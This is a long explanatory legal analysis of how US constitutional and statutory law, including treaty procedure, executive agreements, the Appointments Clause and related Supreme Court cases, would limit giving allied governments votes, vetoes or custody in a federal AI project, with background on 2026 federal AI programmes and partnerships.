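# US constitutional and statutory limits on sharing control of a federal AI project with foreign governments

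## What would sharing control of a federal AI project mean in law?

A federal AI project is a programme to build advanced artificial intelligence that the United States government runs, owns or directs by contract. Several writers have proposed that such a project should include allied governments and give them some say over what it trains, tests and releases. American law has no special rule for this, so the answer has to come from older law on who may hold federal power, who may spend federal money, how the country makes agreements with other countries, and which secrets and technologies may leave it. No federal AI project shares control with allies, and no court has ruled on an arrangement of this kind.

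Two proposals raise the question most directly. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggested that the United States and its allies carry out the largest training runs together in a public-private partnership, which he thought would be more legitimate and secure than a project led by large companies or one state. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sketches a treaty organisation in which member governments invest and hold voting shares. The aim is to keep any single country from controlling AI far beyond human ability, while accepting slower decisions and harder security. The proposal is presented as work in progress, with many specifics probably wrong.

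### Federal AI programmes and bills at the end of 2026

The closest thing to a federal AI project is the Genesis Mission, which the White House announced in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads it, and its goal is to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026). In practice, it is a portfolio of research awards. The first year's cohort included 297 projects, and the October round awarded $159 million to twelve of them (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). These teams will, for example, simulate a fusion device, enlarge a database of RNA structures, and design chips that survive radiation. Los Alamos and Sandia, two national laboratories in New Mexico, lead 13 projects in what Horwath describes as a $5 billion effort (*Los Alamos, Sandia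 to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*, 2026). Companies including Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have added $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits (Wilkinson, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, 2026).

These awards apply AI to science and are not a government attempt to build the most capable general model. Official terms can mislead on this point. President Trump signed an order in September 2026 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and federal press releases now use "Super Intelligence" for systems of every level of ability.

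Japan joined Genesis in June 2026, and each side plans to invest $500 million over five years. Eleven joint teams will draw on twelve American national laboratories and twelve Japanese research institutions, with access to both countries' supercomputers. The Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* describes a pooling of money, researchers and computing time. Japan takes part in the research, but the department still runs the mission. The Kyoto Vision of October 2026 is a looser arrangement. IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) reported that the United States and 16 other countries pledged in it to widen researchers' access to AI tools, data and computing. Such a declaration does not share control of any project.

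The federal government now has considerable influence over private laboratories. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026), lets developers voluntarily give the government access to a new frontier model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. Ten days after the president signed it, the Commerce Department placed two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, under export controls. The government told the company to deny foreign nationals access, according to Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*. It lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to add guardrails, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. At the government's request, OpenAI first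 released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners.

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without an explicit statute. "Licensing" is an advocacy group's label, and the article concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. The events do support a weaker claim, that companies now find federal requests hard to refuse. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that a senior Pentagon official has since threatened export controls against laboratories that do not cooperate. He also sits on the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force under the director of national intelligence that began work in October. The task force told laboratories to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts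 work with a 120-day clock* (2026). The federal government also owns stakes in 40 companies across the economy, according to Klaassen's *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* (2026). A federal AI project could therefore grow out of contracts, requests and shareholdings, without a new agency.

Axios reported in *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) that the June controls left some foreign governments doubting that they could rely on the United States. In October the administration still had not published its framework for frontier models, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed whether the framework bars sharing models with foreign governments as one of the unknowns. An ally in that position has an obvious reason to want a legal right instead of relying on American goodwill.

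Bills in Congress mostly concern regulation. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would submit plans to the department before development and need its approval before deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would also make international agreements and allied coordination part of American policy, according to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Sanders's office, but their purpose would be to prevent superintelligence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions separate proposals for testing models before release. A department that approves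 or stops private work would not itself build AI, and a federal project to do so with allied partners would need its own charter.

### The ladder of allied roles

"Sharing control" covers very different rights. An allied role is any right in the project that a foreign government holds, and these roles can be roughly ranked by how much control they give.

| Allied role | What the ally can do | Where the main legal difficulty lies |
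|---|---|---|
| Information and consultation | Receive reports and comment before a decision | Secrecy and export-control law |
| Testing and inspection | Run its own tests on a model; visit data centres | The same, plus companies' trade secrets |
| Seats and votes | Sit on the governing board and cast votes that count | The Appointments Clause, which says who may appoint federal officers, and how |
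| Veto over named acts | Block a training run, a release or a military use | Limits on handing federal power to outsiders; the president's command of the armed forces |
| Ownership or revenue share | Hold shares or receive part of the income | Congress's power over federal property and money |
| Joint custody of model weights | Hold part of what is needed to run the model | Export control and property law, and the practical effect of a veto |

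Model weights are the learned numbers that make a trained model work. Custody ranks highest because whoever holds the weights can run the model.

The ladder ranks arrangements by how much control an ally gains, but legal difficulty does not rise evenly with control. Letting a foreign official speak but not vote on an advisory panel may raise few legal problems. A foreign engineer who copies the weights to test them may break export-control law, even though the engineer has no say in any decision.

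The label on an arrangement can also hide how much control it shares. Forethought's plan would give the United States 52 percent of the votes, enough to outvote the allies on ordinary matters. Major decisions would also need the support of two thirds of the founding members, which would give the allies a collective veto. Split custody of the model weights has a similar effect by technical means. If the model cannot run until several governments supply their parts of a key, those governments can stop the project whatever its charter says about voting.

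### Three legal shapes

Giving a British official a seat on the project could be a constitutional problem or an ordinary matter, depending largely on what kind of body the project is.

The first option is to house the project in **a federal agency or national laboratory**. Congress creates agencies by statute and funds them by appropriation, a statute that permits withdrawals from the Treasury for a stated purpose. People who hold continuing posts there and exercise significant authority are officers of the United States. Public law therefore applies directly to every degree of shared control. National laboratories differ slightly because contractors run 16 of the Energy Department's 17 and employ most of the scientists. But the department owns the sites and sets the mission, so a promise to share those decisions with an ally is still a promise to share federal power.

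Control of **a private company under federal contract or direction** looks easier to share. The Constitution mainly restrains government, and private shareholders may ordinarily elect whom they like to a board, subject to export controls and federal review of foreign investment. But the government cannot avoid constitutional limits by creating a corporation. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), a case about the passenger railway Amtrak, the Supreme Court held that a corporation is part of the government for purposes of constitutional rights if the government creates it by special law, to pursue governmental objectives, and keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors. In *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015), the Court also treated Amtrak as governmental for separation-of-powers purposes. An existing AI company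 that has a federal contract, or in which the government is a minority shareholder, does not meet the *Lebron* test.

A subtler problem remains if the government directs a private company by contract. Suppose the contract lets the secretary of energy order the company to stop a training run, and the secretary promises an ally never to use that power without the ally's consent. The promise limits a federal power, even though the company is private.

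The remaining form is **a separate international organisation**, a legal person that governments create by agreement. Its staff answer to the organisation, and the United States sends a representative. Allied governments would therefore be voting on the organisation's affairs, which is the best legal argument for this form. The United States is already one voting member among many in the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, which it joined under an act of Congress in 1945. The difficulty is that someone in the US government must have legal authority to join the organisation, fund it, and hand over computers or models. Under the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945, the usual legal immunities are available only to organisations in which the United States takes part under a treaty or an act of Congress. If the organisation's decisions directly bound companies or officials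 inside the United States, the objection about giving away federal power would return.

Real institutions mix these forms. Forethought takes as its model Intelsat, the satellite organisation that began in 1964. The American participant was Comsat, a private company that Congress had authorised by statute in 1962. A joint AI project could have an international board, a private developer and data centres on federal land, and different laws would govern each part.

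### What a president can do alone

The Constitution divides federal power. Congress makes the laws and controls money and property; the president carries out the laws, commands the armed forces and conducts diplomacy; the courts decide cases. This separation of powers creates two kinds of legal limit, and much of the confusion about what is possible comes from mistaking one for the other.

Legal obstacles to sharing control can be statutory or constitutional. If no statute lets a department give a foreign government part of its income, the department may not do so, but Congress can pass one. A statute that forbids the step is a harder obstacle, but Congress can amend it. Neither a new statute nor a treaty can remove a constitutional bar. Four justices said in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that an agreement with a foreign nation cannot free the government from constitutional limits, and a majority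 called the point well established in *Boos v. Barry* (1988). Only a constitutional amendment or a change of mind by the Court would remove such a bar.

For the president's own power the usual starting point is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War President Truman ordered the secretary of commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills and so prevent a strike. No statute authorised the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected such a power five years before. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Robert Jackson, who agreed with the result, wrote a separate opinion that sorts presidential action by its relation to Congress:

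- With Congress's express or implied authorisation, the president's power is at its greatest. He has his own authority plus all that Congress can give him.
- Where Congress has neither granted nor denied authority, he acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight". The outcome may depend on events and on how Congress has behaved.
- Against Congress's expressed or implied will, his power is at its lowest. He can win only if the Constitution gives him the power and denies Congress the right to control it.

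An act that founded a joint AI project and gave allies a defined role would put the president in the first category. A promise to consult allies before each major release, which no statute covers, would probably fall in the second. Handing over nuclear-weapons data protected by the Atomic Energy Act would fall in the third. Even in the first category, Congress cannot authorise what the Constitution forbids the whole federal government to do.

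Jackson's categories can be hard to apply, as the June controls on Anthropic's models show. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the executive branch wide power over exports. If that power covers foreign users' access to an AI model, the administration acted with Congress's authorisation. Otherwise, it acted either in the "zone of twilight", where Congress has neither granted nor denied authority, or against Congress's will. Jackson called his grouping somewhat over-simplified, and in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) the Court described a spectrum instead. Presidents rarely win when they act against Congress's will. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015) the Court did let a president disregard a statute about passports, but on the narrow ground that the president alone decides which foreign governments and territorial claims the United States recognises.

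### How much each kind of authority is worth

A Supreme Court holding, the part of a decision needed to settle the case, binds every lower court. Remarks beyond the holding and separate opinions carry less weight, though later majorities have adopted the framework in Justice Jackson's separate opinion as the standard one. No Supreme Court holding covers a joint AI project, so lawyers have to argue from cases about railways, steel mills and passports, and a court could decide that advanced AI is different.

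Much of the more relevant material comes from the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on what is lawful. Agencies treat its opinions as binding, but courts do not have to follow them, and a later administration can withdraw them. OLC also works for the president whose powers it describes, so its broader claims about those powers should be read cautiously. Its opinions still matter because many of these disputes would never reach a judge. A plaintiff needs a concrete injury, which a company might have if it lost a contract because of an ally's vote on a federal board, but a citizen who merely dislikes the vote does not.

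Courts give some weight to past practice when they decide how power is divided between Congress and the president. In *Dames & Moore* the Court upheld a presidential settlement of claims against Iran partly because Congress had long accepted such settlements, and in *NLRB v. Noel Canning* (2014) it gave weight to two centuries of practice on temporary appointments. But a common practice can still be unconstitutional. Congress had written legislative vetoes, which let one or both houses cancel executive decisions, into nearly 200 statutes before the Court struck them down in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). An older military or scientific partnership is therefore useful evidence that a joint AI project would be lawful, and better evidence if Congress knew about the partnership and funded it. Scholarly argument is not binding, but it is sometimes the only guidance available for the upper rungs of the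 ladder.

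## When does an agreement with allies need the Senate or Congress?

If an ally such as Britain or Japan wanted a guaranteed right to inspect, vote or veto, the United States would have to promise it in an international agreement. The United States makes four main kinds of agreement, which differ in who must approve them and how much they can change US law.

### The four instruments

The Constitution describes only one way to make an international agreement, the **Article II treaty**, which needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present before the president can ratify it. The Senate can attach conditions, which the president must accept in order to ratify the treaty, according to Mulligan's *International Law and Agreements* (2023), a guide written for Congress. A **congressional-executive agreement** rests on an ordinary act of Congress. Congress can pass the act in advance, as it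 did in 2018 for data-sharing agreements with certain foreign governments, or approve a finished text, as it did in 2020 for the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada.

A **sole executive agreement** binds the country under the president's own constitutional authority, without a vote in either house. A **nonbinding arrangement**, such as a joint declaration or most memoranda of understanding, creates political expectations but no legal duty.

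| Instrument | Who approves it | Force inside the United States | How common it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | The president and two thirds of the senators present | Equal to a federal statute if courts can apply it directly; otherwise it needs an act of Congress | Fewer than one in ten binding agreements |
| Congressional-executive agreement | The president and both houses of Congress | Usually that of the statute behind it | The large majority of binding agreements |
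| Sole executive agreement | The president | Can displace state law in some fields, but not ordinarily a federal statute | A small share |
| Nonbinding arrangement | The president or an agency | None | Very common, with no complete count |

Lawyers call an agreement self-executing if courts can apply it directly. An agreement that is not self-executing still binds the United States towards other countries, but nobody can enforce it in an American court until Congress passes a law to carry it out.

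Presidents also make agreements under the authority of an earlier treaty, for example to run a military base in an allied country. An administration might try to base a joint AI project on the North Atlantic Treaty. Senators have objected when they thought a president was reading a treaty too broadly, and that treaty's general promise of mutual aid would be a weak basis for giving foreign governments votes on the project's board.

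Mulligan cites estimates that executive agreements of all kinds make up more than 90 percent of the country's binding international agreements. Congress has authorized or approved most of them. The Congressional Research Service study *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001) reported that about 88 percent of the agreements made between 1946 and 1972 rested at least partly on a statute, and under 6 percent rested on the president's authority alone.

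The choice between a treaty and a statute can determine whether a project gets enough votes. Thirty-four senators can block a treaty if all 100 vote. A statute must also pass the House but needs only a majority in each chamber, though ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes.

### How the State Department chooses, and what Congress hears

The State Department chooses among these forms under its Circular 175 procedure, which takes its name from a circular of 1955. The U.S. State Department's *Negotiation and Conclusion* (2006), a chapter of its Foreign Affairs Manual, lists eight factors:

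- how far the agreement brings commitments or risks for the nation as a whole
- whether the parties intend it to affect state laws
- whether it can take effect without new legislation
- past American practice with similar agreements
- which form Congress prefers
- how formal the agreement should be
- how long it will last, how soon the country needs it, and whether it is routine
- general international practice

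For a joint AI project, these factors don't all favour the same form of agreement. A foreign veto over training the most capable models would affect the whole nation, which favours a treaty. New spending would need legislation whichever form the governments chose. Past practice is mixed, since the United States has usually made alliances by treaty but has joined trade bodies and development banks by statute. The manual assigns no weights to the factors, so an administration can usually defend the form it prefers.

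Other parts of the manual are stricter. No official may open even exploratory talks on a significant agreement without written authority from the secretary of state or a delegate. The department will not authorise a promise of funds, goods or services beyond the approved budget unless the president's budget covers it or the president has decided to seek the money. Under the manual, an agreement made on the president's sole authority must also be consistent with legislation validly enacted by Congress. These are the executive branch's own rules, but they make it harder for an energy secretary to informally promise an ally a share of the project.

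Congress has a separate right to be told about executive agreements. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the secretary of state to send Congress their text within 60 days after they took effect. The defence authorisation act for 2023 replaced this with monthly reports to congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees, and it requires the secretary to publish most texts within 120 days. These duties also cover a nonbinding arrangement if it is likely to have a significant impact on foreign policy or is the subject of a written communication between the secretary and a committee's chair or senior minority member.

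The State Department's rule under the amended act, published in the Federal Register (2023), treats new policy initiatives, budget effects and congressional interest as signs that an agreement is significant. An agreement to give allies early access to the government's most capable model would probably show all three.

However, the act's duty to report nonbinding arrangements does not cover those made under the legal authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. Congress should therefore learn of a significant memorandum with Britain if the Energy Department ran the AI project, but might not if the Pentagon ran it. Both departments would have to report a binding agreement, though under the State Department's rule, failing to follow the procedure does not make an agreement invalid.

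Under the same rule, whether a document is binding depends mainly on whether the governments intend to bind themselves under international law, and its title does not settle the question. Precise terms are evidence of that intent. The rule lists continuing scientific or technical cooperation, including pooling data, among the arrangements that may amount to binding agreements. A detailed memorandum in which allies contributed computers and data in return for fixed testing rights could therefore be binding, unless the text clearly disclaimed any legal duty.

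### What the courts have allowed

*Reid v. Covert* (1957) shows that the Constitution limits every kind of agreement. Clarice Covert killed her husband, an American air force sergeant, at a base in England. A court-martial tried her without a jury under a military statute, and an executive agreement with Britain left such cases to American military courts. The Supreme Court held that the military could not try civilian dependants for capital crimes in peacetime. The agreement with Britain could not authorize such a trial. Likewise, if the Appointments Clause bars a foreign official from some post in the project, a treaty cannot authorize the official to hold it.

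Within constitutional limits, a treaty can expand Congress's power to legislate. Lower federal courts had ruled that Congress could not regulate the hunting of migratory birds. The United States then made a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, to protect the birds, and Congress passed a law to carry it out. Missouri sued to stop the federal game warden from enforcing that law. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court held that a valid treaty allowed Congress to pass the laws needed to carry it out, even if Congress might have lacked that power before.

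The Court could have narrowed that holding in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Federal prosecutors had charged Carol Anne Bond under the law that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, after she spread chemicals on a romantic rival's car door and mailbox. The Court overturned her conviction by reading the statute not to cover such a local crime, so it left *Holland* unchanged. Three justices would have found the statute unconstitutional in her case. Congress would have little need to rely on *Holland* for a joint AI project, because it already has broad powers over spending, foreign commerce, defence and federal property.

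*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) matters more to an international AI board. Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death, though police had never told him of his treaty right to contact his consulate. The International Court of Justice ruled that the United States must review his case and those of some 50 other Mexicans, and President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. The Supreme Court held that the ruling was not binding law in American courts because the treaties behind it were not self-executing. It also held that the president could not make the ruling domestic law on his own.

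If a board of allied governments voted to halt a training run at a private American company, the United States might owe its allies a duty to stop the run. But the vote would not bind the company unless a self-executing treaty, a statute or the company's own contract made it binding.

Courts have been most willing to uphold agreements that presidents make alone when those agreements settle claims against foreign governments. *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) arose from an engineering company's lawsuit against Iran's atomic energy organisation for about $3.4 million. To free the American hostages in Tehran, the United States had agreed to end such lawsuits and send the claims to an international tribunal. The Supreme Court held that an emergency-powers statute let the president move Iran's frozen assets. No statute specifically let him suspend the lawsuits, so the Court upheld that step based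 on Congress's long acceptance of such settlements.

*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) limited the states further. California had ordered insurers to disclose policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their heirs. President Clinton had agreed with Germany that a German fund would handle their insurance claims. The agreement did not expressly override state law, but the Court held by five votes to four that California could not enforce its statute because it interfered with the president's foreign policy. An administration could cite the case against a state AI law that obstructed an agreement with allies. The argument would be weaker than in *Garamendi*, where the president was using a long-established power to settle claims arising from a war.

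In *Medellín* the Court suggested that *Dames & Moore* covers only a narrow set of cases backed by a particularly long practice. There is no comparable practice of letting foreign governments control federal research. The nearest precedent is President Roosevelt's secret Quebec Agreement of 1943, which gave Britain a say over the use of the atomic bomb, but Congress did not know about the agreement and so can hardly have accepted it.

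A federal statute is a stronger obstacle to an executive agreement than a state law is. In *United States v. Guy W. Capps* (1953), a federal appeals court refused to enforce an executive agreement with Canada on potato imports because the president had bypassed the procedure Congress had set. The Supreme Court affirmed the result on other grounds, so the appeals court's reasoning is binding only within its circuit. But that reasoning is consistent with the State Department's manual and with Justice Jackson's view that presidential power is weakest when the president acts against the will of Congress.

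Daniel Bodansky and Peter Spiro, and separately Harold Koh, have argued that a president needs no specific authorisation for an agreement if existing law lets him carry it out, no law has to change and Congress has not objected. The Obama administration used similar reasoning for an agreement on counterfeit goods. Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith reply that every binding agreement needs a legal basis in the Constitution, a treaty or a statute, as Mulligan records.

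No court has settled this dispute, which could matter a great deal for an AI project. The Energy Department already has authority to run computers and fund research. On the broader view, that authority might be enough for a binding agreement to let allied scientists use the computers. It would not be enough to give an ally a veto over a decision that a statute assigns to the secretary.

### Can a statute do the work of a treaty?

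The Senate passed the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) in 1993 by 61 votes to 38, which was enough for a statute but five votes short of the two thirds a treaty needs. A labour union and a group that promotes American-made goods later sued, arguing that NAFTA was invalid because it should have been a treaty. In *Made in the USA Foundation v. United States* (2001), a federal appeals court dismissed the case without deciding who was right. It held that whether a commercial agreement such as NAFTA needs the Senate's two-thirds vote is a political question, which judges should not decide.

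The decision left scholars and politicians to argue the question. Bruce Ackerman and David Golove, in *Is NAFTA Constitutional?* (1995), argued that the two routes had become fully interchangeable in the 1940s. Many Americans blamed the Senate's minority veto for keeping the country out of the League of Nations, and in 1945 the House voted for a constitutional amendment to replace that veto with majorities in both houses. The amendment went no further, but the Senate began to accept major agreements as statutes, including those creating the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund.

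Laurence Tribe replied in *Taking Text and Structure Seriously* (1995) that political practice cannot change the Constitution, and that significant agreements have to go through the Treaty Clause. The textual argument is strong, because a two-thirds requirement protects very little if the president can avoid it by asking for a simple majority. But Tribe's position would cast doubt on some of the most important agreements of the last eighty years.

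John Yoo took a middle position in *Laws as Treaties?* (2001). He accepted statutes for subjects within Congress's listed powers, such as foreign trade, but thought that agreements on military alliances, arms control and human rights need to be treaties. Oona Hathaway, in *Treaties' End* (2008), wanted to make nearly all agreements by statute. She preferred statutes partly because they are more democratic, since the House also votes on them, and partly because a single statute can both approve an agreement and carry it out. She would still use treaties for matters beyond Congress's legislative powers.

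Ackerman and Golove, and Hathaway, would accept a statute for an AI agreement that touched defence and sovereignty. Tribe's view suggests that any agreement giving allies real control would need to be a treaty, because few commitments would be more significant. Under Yoo's view, the answer would depend on the terms. A statute could cover a shared research body, federal computing time and export licences, which all fall within Congress's ordinary powers. But a promise to defend allied data centres looks like an alliance, and a promise not to use a model in weapons looks like arms control, so both would probably need a treaty.

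Past practice gives some support to the argument for requiring a treaty. Mulligan notes that the United States has traditionally made mutual defence pacts, and many arms-control agreements, by treaty. The Senate has also declared that it will consider agreements to limit American forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" only as treaties. But a statute dating from 1961 allows such limits under either a treaty or further legislation, and both houses of Congress approved the 1972 interim agreement with the Soviet Union on strategic weapons by joint resolution. The Senate's declaration does not repeal the statute, though it is good evidence of what senators want.

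Congress could probably approve most of a joint AI project by statute. Long practice and most scholars support this view, but no court has held that statutes and treaties are fully interchangeable ways to approve an international agreement. The project would need legislation anyway, because even a treaty cannot draw money from the Treasury. A treaty would be safer for a mutual defence promise or a lasting limit on military use, and the Senate might insist on one. The governments could also use a treaty for the security promises and a statute for the project itself.

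### How much happens without binding law

Pax Silica, the broadest American-led partnership on AI, operates without the approval of the Senate or Congress. It is a State Department initiative to secure the minerals, chips, energy and data centres on which AI depends. Seven countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF. Official notices confirm several of the later signatories. The Swedish foreign ministry's *Sweden joins Pax Silica initiative* (2026) reports that the country's foreign minister signed in March, and the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced in June that the Commission had signed for the European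 Union.

The wording of the *Pax Silica Declaration* explains how so many governments could join so quickly. In the version published by the Lithuanian government, the signatories "affirm", "recognize", "encourage" and "intend". The nearest they come to a promise on access to technology is that they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners". The text sets no amounts, deadlines or procedures for disputes. Under the State Department's test, language this general normally shows that governments do not intend to bind themselves.

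The text has also changed without a treaty amendment. The December 2025 version in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* mentioned President Trump's call for a new era of economic diplomacy and "countries or entities of concern", but the Lithuanian version mentions neither.

European governments checked the declaration's legal effect before joining. The European Commission told member states that it was "not legally binding" and left the Union free to regulate, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission to have EU join*. But the Commission also joined on the understanding that an August 2025 joint statement with the United States guaranteed Europe's access to advanced chips. The Dutch government had described its commitments as legally nonbinding too, so Europe was relying on a second political promise to make up for the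 weakness of the first.

In November 2026 ten of the Pax Silica countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, which sets out a common framework for identifying and protecting sensitive technologies. The State Department called the result a "working partnership", according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). The declaration proposes five working groups, on subjects such as supply chains and security. These could coordinate a good deal of policy, but such groups have no vote over an American programme.

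This approach is limited when an agreement needs funding. In March 2026, the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica fund and would work with Congress to allocate it. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), an article datelined November 17 from the small specialist outlet Bureaucracy Times, reports that the records the outlet examined did not establish how much of this money Congress had appropriated or the department had spent.

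The United States has used memoranda to cooperate more closely with individual allies. In September 2025 it signed a "Technology Prosperity Deal" with Britain on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy, and similar memoranda with Japan and South Korea followed in October. These provide for joint research and closer work between national AI institutes, but none gives an ally control of an American project. The United States was able to suspend the British deal in December 2025, over trade disagreements, without breaking a treaty.

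### Where the president's own authority runs out

As a rule of thumb, a president acting alone can commit the country only to what he could do with the powers and money he already has. No court has put the rule in these words, but it fits *Youngstown*, *Medellín* and the State Department's manual. It is slightly cautious, since *Dames & Moore* let a president go further in a field where Congress had long accepted the practice.

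Without Congress or the Senate, a president could probably promise to consult Japan before releasing a government model, or let British experts comment on unclassified test results. The president would need approval from Congress to commit money it has not appropriated, to give a foreign board power over private companies, or to give an ally a decision that a statute assigns to an American official. Accepting a militarily significant limit on American weapons would require at least a statute, and perhaps a treaty.

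Calling an agreement a memorandum removes the legal duty to the ally but gives the president no more power, and officials who carry it out must still obey existing statutes. For example, if the Atomic Energy Act forbids an engineer to show certain weapons data to a British colleague, the president cannot permit it by signing a memorandum.

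## Can foreign officials sit and vote on the project's governing board?

A treaty or statute can promise an ally a seat on the project's board, but if the seat is a federal office, the appointment must satisfy the Appointments Clause. An allied official could probably attend meetings and give advice without constitutional problems. To vote on the board of a federal agency, the official would probably need an appointment from the president or a department head, and the president would have to be free to have them dismissed. Allied governments could choose their own voting members if the project were a separate international organisation, but lawyers disagree about how much power such a body may exercise inside the United States.

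### Who counts as an officer

Under the Appointments Clause, the president nominates ambassadors, judges and "all other Officers of the United States", and appoints them with the Senate's consent. Congress may let the president, a court or the head of a department appoint "inferior Officers" without the Senate's consent. No one else, including Congress or a foreign government, may appoint an officer.

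The Supreme Court set the modern test for who counts as an officer in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), a case about the Federal Election Commission. Congressional officials chose four of the commission's six voting members, and the president chose the other two. The Court held that anyone with a federal appointment who exercises "significant authority pursuant to the laws of the United States" is an officer. Writing binding rules and suing in the government's name met that standard, so the commission could not do either until Congress changed how its members were appointed. It could still gather information, and its past decisions stood.

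In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Court said that an officer must hold a continuing position established by law and exercise significant authority. Raymond Lucia, an investment adviser, had lost his case before an administrative law judge whom staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission had chosen. The Court held that such judges are officers, so the commission itself had to appoint them, and it gave Lucia a new hearing before a different judge.

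A job that lasts for a single case usually fails the first requirement for an office, that the position be continuing. In *Auffmordt v. Hedden* (1890), the Supreme Court held that a merchant picked by the customs service to help value one importer's goods was not an officer, even though the valuation was final, because the job ended with the case. The Congressional Research Service's *The Appointments Clause* (2026) explains that a post with a fixed term is still continuing if the next holder would take over the same duties. An ally's seat on a standing board would be continuing, but a foreign scientist brought in to judge one disputed test might not hold an office.

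The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) set out the executive branch's test for a federal office in *Officers of the United States Within the Meaning of the Appointments Clause* (2007). A post is an office if it is continuing and carries part of the federal government's sovereign power. That power is mainly the ability to bind the government or private people, but it also includes representing the country abroad and commanding military force. OLC excluded ordinary contractors and people who only give advice.

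The clause also affects which officers need the Senate's consent. In *Edmond v. United States* (1997), the Court defined inferior officers as those whose work a Senate-confirmed official directs and supervises at some level. The judges in that case sat on a Coast Guard appeals court, and higher officials could dismiss them or reverse their decisions. *United States v. Arthrex* (2021) concerned patent judges whose rulings no confirmed official could review. The Court held that inferior officers could not have such power, and it let the head of the patent office overrule the judges.

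*Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025) is the most useful of these cases for an AI board. A task force of 16 volunteer experts decides which preventive health services most private insurers must cover without charge. Employers who objected to covering HIV-prevention drugs argued that the experts needed Senate confirmation. The Court ruled 6–3 that they were inferior officers and did not need it, because the health secretary could dismiss them at will and block their recommendations from taking effect. Outside experts can therefore cast votes that bind private companies, as long as a Senate-confirmed official can overrule them.

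### A member who votes and an adviser who does not

Suppose the Energy Department owns the project, and a nine-member board decides by majority vote which models to train and which to release. One member is a British official. The seat is permanent, so the remaining question is whether that official's votes amount to significant authority.

Board members probably exercise "significant authority", which would make them officers of the United States under *Buckley*, if they decide what happens to federal money and property or what private contractors must do. It does not matter that no member can decide anything alone, since the same was true of each election commissioner in *Buckley*. A defender of the arrangement could answer that training a model is research, whereas the Court's examples of significant authority are making rules, enforcing the law and judging disputes. The Congressional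 Research Service notes that the Court has not decided when control over grants or contracts is enough. But Chief Justice John Marshall held in *United States v. Maurice* (1823) that an army agent who bought materials and paid for fortifications was an officer. A vote on spending billions of dollars on a training run looks at least as important.

If the British member is an officer, the method of appointment depends on whether anyone below the president can overrule the board. If nobody can, *Arthrex* suggests that every member is a principal officer, so the president would have to nominate the British member and the Senate would have to confirm them. If the energy secretary can reverse the board's decisions and dismiss its members, *Braidwood* suggests that they are inferior officers, and Congress could let the secretary appoint them. This design is easier to defend in court but less useful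 to Britain, because the secretary could cancel the result of a vote the British member had won.

Britain would also want to choose its own member. The Congressional Research Service reads *Braidwood* and older cases to allow outsiders to help select an officer if the appointing official makes the final decision. Letting outsiders make the whole choice might violate the clause. A treaty could therefore let Britain propose names, but requiring the president to appoint Britain's choice would be much riskier because the appointment would be a formality.

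A foreign official who only advises the board raises far fewer legal problems. OLC concluded in 1983 that members of a purely advisory shipping commission did not need to be officers, because they could neither enforce the law nor bind the government. The same reasoning would cover an allied official who attended the AI board's meetings, read its papers and argued for a delay but had no vote. In *FEC v. NRA Political Victory Fund* (1993), a federal appeals court did object even to non-voting members of the Federal Election Commission, because their presence could influence the others. But those members were agents of Congress, and the court was concerned that Congress was intruding on the executive branch. An allied adviser invited by the president would not raise that concern.

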